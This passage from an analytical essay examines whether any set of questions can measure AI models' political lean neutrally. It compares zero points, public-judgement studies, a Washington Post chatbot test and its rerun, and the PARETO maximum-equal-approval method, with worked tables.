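- the result for each issue, so that others can drop, add or reweight issues
- the range of scores under other reasonable selections, and whether the measurer chose those selections before seeing the results

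## Whether any set of questions can be neutral

A measurer could disclose everything on that list and critics could still say the questions favour one side. Sometimes they object only to a particular set of questions, and a better selection would answer them. Some critics go further and argue that nobody could write a neutral set.

### The case against every list

Deciding whether a question counts as contested already involves taking a position on it. Many supporters of same-sex marriage would object to a list that includes it, because that treats the matter as open, while many opponents would object to leaving it out, because that treats the matter as closed. Adopting a rule, such as including questions on which reasonable people disagree, doesn't avoid the problem, because someone has to choose the rule.

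Every list of contested questions is also specific to a population and a period. Abortion divides American parties but not Swedish ones, so anyone writing a list for everyone would have to decide how much weight to give each country's disputes.

A list of questions also doesn't determine where the centre of its scale belongs, and neither do the models' answers. As with the quizzes, moving the centre changes how many models count as left-leaning without changing their order.

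Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about AI systems in general in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*. They define neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They argue that the middle of the spectrum isn't neutral, because moderate views are a political position too, and that declining to act helps whichever side is already stronger. In their view, even aiming for neutrality means endorsing particular values, such as tolerance and civility. They also argue that nobody could confirm that a system was neutral, because nobody can fully know a decision-maker's intentions or foresee the consequences.

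These arguments differ in strength. The argument about intentions and consequences shows that neutrality is hard to verify, not that it is impossible. The argument about inaction applies directly to item sets, because leaving out an issue hides any slant on it. The argument about moderates is a good objection to a zero point in the middle of a scale, but it is weaker against zero points that don't require the model to hold any position.

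### One question under different zero points

Researchers measure political lean from at least five neutral points: the middle of the answer scale, the average citizen, the midpoint between the parties, equal help for both sides, and equal approval from both sides. These can give different results even for a single question.

In Pew's poll, 81% of Americans supported background checks on private gun sales. That is also the midpoint between Democrats' and Republicans' levels of support, but nearly all House Republicans voted against the checks. The table compares a model that always answers yes with one that answers yes in half its runs, counting yes as the left-wing answer.

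| Zero point | What counts as neutral | Model that always says yes | Model that says yes half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the scale | 50% yes | 50 points left | Neutral |
| Average citizen | 81% yes | 19 points left | 31 points right |
| Midpoint between the parties' voters | 81% yes | 19 points left | 31 points right |
| Midpoint between the parties' votes in the House | About 50% yes | About 50 points left | About neutral |
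| Equal help | Equally good essays for and against | Depends on its essays | Depends on its essays |
| Equal approval | A reply that both sides approve of equally, and as much as possible | Depends on its readers | Depends on its readers |

The model that says yes half the time is therefore neutral in some rows and well to the right in others, although its answers don't change. The average citizen and the midpoint between the two parties' voters give the same baseline here, but they differ when one party is much larger. If one party has 70% of the voters and 95% of them support a policy, while 5% of the other party's voters do, average support is 68% and the midpoint is 50%.

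The choice should depend on the purpose. A researcher who wants to know whether a model resembles the public needs to compare it with the average citizen, while a company whose users ask for essays has more reason to care whether the model helps both sides equally. But someone still has to decide what the two sides are. The opposite of requiring background checks on private gun sales could be keeping the current law or abolishing the checks that licensed dealers already make.

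Neutrality could also mean that a model never changes anyone's political opinions. Stray (2025) rejects this definition in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, because training a model to have no effect on voters would produce one that hides good arguments or even lies to stop people changing their minds. If one side has better facts, readers should be able to find out.

### Approximation and fair procedure

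Fisher and colleagues still propose eight ways to approximate neutrality, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality can be a matter of degree. For a single reply, a model can refuse, give related information without answering, present all reasonable viewpoints, or label its own bias. A developer can make the whole system treat every user alike, make it mirror each user's politics, or document its biases. Across the market, people can choose among systems with different slants.

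This is sensible practical advice, but "closer to neutral" is hard to define. An engineer can call one table flatter than another, even though no real table is perfectly flat, because flatness has an agreed definition. Neutrality has several rival definitions, so a change can move a model towards one and away from another. For example, the eight approximations include both treating every user alike and mirroring each user's politics, but no system can fully do both.

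The researchers' own test of current models shows how hard it is to avoid deciding which questions are contested. They chose a desired kind of reply for each group of questions and described these choices as subjective. A model was supposed to present several viewpoints on political opinions, including 40 statements from the Political Compass, but answer directly on 48 statements based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several viewpoints on 68.8% of the rights statements, which counted as a departure from the desired reply. But the declaration includes a right to medical care, and PARETO's 20 contested issues include whether the US government must make sure everyone has health coverage.

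Another reply is that a fair procedure is enough. Fisher and colleagues mention one version, neutrality of justification, which requires only that political principles not rest on the superiority of one idea of the good life. They grant that it may be possible for people who accept values such as tolerance. For an item set, this might mean that each party nominates issues, some are drawn at random, and the measurer publishes the rules before testing any model.

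Critics can object that someone still has to decide which parties may nominate. That is true, but a measurer makes such decisions once, in general terms and before seeing a score, so it is much harder to steer them towards a wanted result. The procedural reply seems the better one because it rests on a weaker claim than neutrality, namely that no side could rig the list, and a government buyer may not need "neutral" to mean more than that.

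### Letting the public judge

Stanford HAI's policy brief *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) calls for studies of which approximations of neutrality users value. One proposal is to let users decide what counts as slanted. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, argues in *AI's Political Architecture* that contested political issues have no ground truth, so ordinary Americans should judge the answers and companies should not grade themselves.

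Hall had tested the idea with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer. They put questions on 30 political topics to 24 models and had 10,007 Americans compare the answers in pairs. The participants made 180,126 assessments, or 18 per person, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025). They saw nearly all the models as leaning left, and judged one widely used model to lean left on 24 of the 30 topics.

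Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that readers from both parties saw a left slant in nearly every model's answer to 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times as large as that of Google's, which were on average statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Models from Elon Musk's xAI, which advertises unbiased answers, had the second-largest perceived left slant.

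The Democrats' judgements are the most convincing part of the evidence. People with strong views tend to see even-handed coverage as biased against them, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. This effect could explain why Republicans saw a left slant, but it should also have made Democrats see a right slant, and they mostly didn't.

Researchers still make several decisions when they rely on public judgement. In *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), Polarization Research Lab describes its topics as 30 of the most salient issues in American politics, so it chose them by salience. Westwood and colleagues also asked respondents what else they would ask the models and added some of those prompts, giving the public a small part in writing the list.

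The measured lean also depends on the mix of readers. Suppose Republicans rate an answer −0.3 (left) and Democrats rate it +0.1 (right). A panel with equal numbers of each gives an average of −0.1, while a panel that is three-quarters Democratic gives an average of zero.

Readers can also be wrong. Hall accepts that an answer may seem neutral without being correct, and recalls that in 2024 Gemini wouldn't say whether Hitler had harmed society more than Elon Musk's memes. Wording may mislead readers too. When the researchers told models to be neutral, the answers used more words such as "complex" and "balance", and readers saw less slant. At least one of those answers, on the death penalty, gave strong arguments for both sides. But a model could learn to use such words without giving balanced arguments, and few readers would notice that an answer left out a fact they didn't know.

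### The Washington Post test

In June 2026 the Washington Post based a test on the Westwood questions and published the results as *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased? We tested them*. The Post told the chatbots to answer in no more than 30 words at a ninth-grade level, and recorded whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers.

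The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 took one side in 43% of its answers and presented both sides in the other 57%. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but its left-leaning answers still outnumbered them. Even Arya, Gab's conservative chatbot, gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. Either Gab's tuning had little effect on these topics, or the test's definition of a right-leaning argument doesn't match what conservatives think.

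A critic who reran the test found evidence for the mismatch. One question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. The test treated yes as the right-wing answer, although most Republicans would say no. The critic removed the Post's instructions step by step, then dropped questions like the one about conquest. The table shows the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments, with the Post's own figures in the top row.

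| Version of the test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's instructions | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

A question passed the last step only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured its left-wing answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured its right-wing one. The percentages imply that the critic ran each of 30 questions five times and kept 19. If so, the 11 dropped questions accounted for 36 of GPT-5.5's 51 one-sided answers and all 14 of Claude's.

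The word limit also did a lot of damage, since 30 words barely leave room for one argument. An answer with arguments from both sides can still favour one of them, though. When the critic had two newer models apply a stricter standard to the 19 remaining questions, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5% of Claude's showed at least some preference for the left. So the direction of the Post's result held up better than its size. (The critic's 30% threshold is also a choice, and the two graders came from the companies that made the tested models.)

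Partisan questions can't reveal all of a model's values. In *Are AI chatbots politically biased*, from the University of Michigan School of Information, Ceren Budak, who studies digital platforms at the school, warns that companies' decisions can introduce biases beyond party politics.

### Maximum equal approval

Stray and colleagues also rely on readers, but they ask whether readers approve of an answer instead of whether it seems slanted, and they group readers by position on the issue instead of by party. They reason that mediators in a conflict need to be neutral so that both sides trust them, so a neutral answer is one that both sides approve of as much as possible.

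Let $s_1(x,y)$ be one side's average approval of reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and $s_2(x,y)$ the other side's, both from 0 to 1. A reply is on the Pareto frontier, $\mathcal{P}(x)$, if no other reply would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The neutral reply is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap:

$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{P}(x)} \left| s_1(x,y) - s_2(x,y) \right|$$

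Here are four invented replies to a question about raising the minimum wage.

| Reply | Supporters' approval | Opponents' approval | Gap | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for the increase | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Mildly favours the increase | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.12 | Yes |
| Gives each side's best case | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Vague refusal | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | No |

Both sides approve of the refusal equally, but they both prefer the reply that gives each side's best case. The refusal therefore isn't on the frontier, and the reply with both cases is neutral under the definition. Along the frontier, more approval from one side always means less from the other. So if the frontier has no breaks and includes some replies that each side likes more than the other does, it crosses the line of equal approval exactly once, at the neutral point.

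### What PARETO found

PARETO used ten questions on each of 20 US issues. The questions ranged from strongly for a policy to strongly against it, and nearly all came from Reddit posts. Five models answered each of the 200 questions in about 150 words, with no instruction on what stance to take. GPT-5.4 also wrote a case for each side and a balanced answer, which gave the two sides a paragraph each, equal in length and in varying order. Each of the 7,434 participants stated a position on four issues and rated one answer on each.

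| Answer | Conservative side's approval | Liberal side's approval | Issues on the frontier (of 20) | Issues on which it was the neutral answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 13 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 7 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 10 | 0 |
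| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 17 | 12 |

Four of the five default answers pleased liberals more. Grok favoured different sides on different issues, but its average gap between the sides was as small as the balanced answer's, so anyone who looked only at that gap would call both neutral. On 19 of the 20 issues, some other answer pleased one side more than Grok's did without pleasing the other less.

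On average, the two sides' approval of the balanced answers differed by less than five points. Each side also approved of them nearly as much as an answer that argued its own case, with an average gap of less than 10 points. The gap was larger on some issues, with conservatives' approval falling by 26 points on abortion and liberals' by 14 on moving police money to social services. The researchers attribute these drops to readers who disapproved of including the other side at all.

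Results for single issues are less certain. The 29,736 rated answers average about 186 per issue and kind of answer, or about 93 per side if split equally. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3, which is a guess, the gap on one issue has a standard error of about 0.04. Chance could therefore have determined which side rated higher on some issues where the gap was small.

### What the researchers still chose by hand

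Maximum equal approval largely solves the zero-point problem. It sets a separate zero for each issue, based on the approval of people who disagree about it, so adding or removing other issues can't change it. But the choice of issues still affects any claim about a model's average lean. Most defaults got more approval from the conservative side on school vouchers and on constitutional protection for hate speech. A list with more issues like those would have shown a smaller liberal lean.

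Stray and colleagues picked the 20 issues by hand, guided by the Westwood topics and by surveys on the country's most important problems. The Westwood study, the Post's test and PARETO therefore draw partly on the same list of topics, so their agreement that most models lean left is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

The researchers also chose one "canonical" question per issue to sort people into sides. For guns, they compared three questions that pollsters had used for years and based theirs on the one that had appeared in the most surveys. In their version, respondents say whether the government should "impose stricter gun control measures or protect broad Second Amendment rights", so someone who wants both has to pick one.

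Small differences in a question can move people between sides. The study's published tables give two versions of the student debt question, one about cancelling $10,000 per borrower and the other about cancelling college debt with no limit. A person who supports the first and opposes the second would change sides depending on the version used, and this would change the approval that the study records for each side.

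### Third sides, small minorities and people who reject the question

Many issues have more than two sides. For immigrants without legal status, some people want a path to citizenship, some want work permits and some want deportation. Stray and colleagues say their definition extends to such cases with a different measure of imbalance, but whoever applies it has to choose that measure, and different measures can change what counts as most neutral.

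Suppose one reply gets approval of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.55 from the three groups, and another gets 0.54, 0.62 and 0.52. Neither is better for all three groups. The second is better if the rule is to minimize the gap between the most and least satisfied groups (0.10 against 0.25), but the first is better if the rule is to maximize the approval of the least satisfied group (0.55 against 0.52). With two sides and an unbroken frontier, these two rules always agree.

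Presenting every side requires deciding whether a small minority counts as one. The researchers suggest a rule from the theory of fair representation: if an answer can present $k$ positions, any group that shares similar views and makes up at least $1/k$ of the population deserves one. An answer with four positions would guarantee a place to groups of 25% or more. Including every group of 5% or more would take 20 positions, which leaves seven or eight words for each in a 150-word answer.

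The rule depends on how many people hold a view, so it would admit a popular falsehood and could leave out a good argument that few people have heard. Once a small group qualifies, equal approval gives it as much weight as a large one. Stray and colleagues defend this by arguing that minorities usually have less power. That is often true, but a tiny group of very rich people would also get equal weight.

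People who deny that a question has two sides are the hardest to accommodate. A PARETO participant who disliked a balanced answer on school vouchers wrote that "There are not two sides of this coin". Such a person gives a low rating to any answer that treats the other side as reasonable, and under the definition, those low ratings move the neutral point towards that person's view.

Suppose the two sides' approval scores add up to 1.4 for every reply on the frontier, so the neutral reply gets 0.7 from each. If side B then rates every reply 0.1 lower, the reply that counts as neutral is now one that gets 0.65 from each side, and B would otherwise have rated it 0.75. B's harsher ratings therefore shift the neutral reply toward what B prefers, whether they come from principle, tactics or a general distrust of AI.

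The researchers would still exclude some positions, such as incitement to imminent violence, and someone has to decide which ones. For the remaining cases, a measurer could let participants answer that the question has only one acceptable side or that the options are wrong, and publish how many did. The two-sided result still describes the dispute fairly if 3% of participants reject a question, but if 30% do, the measurer should probably report those participants' approval separately or write a different question.
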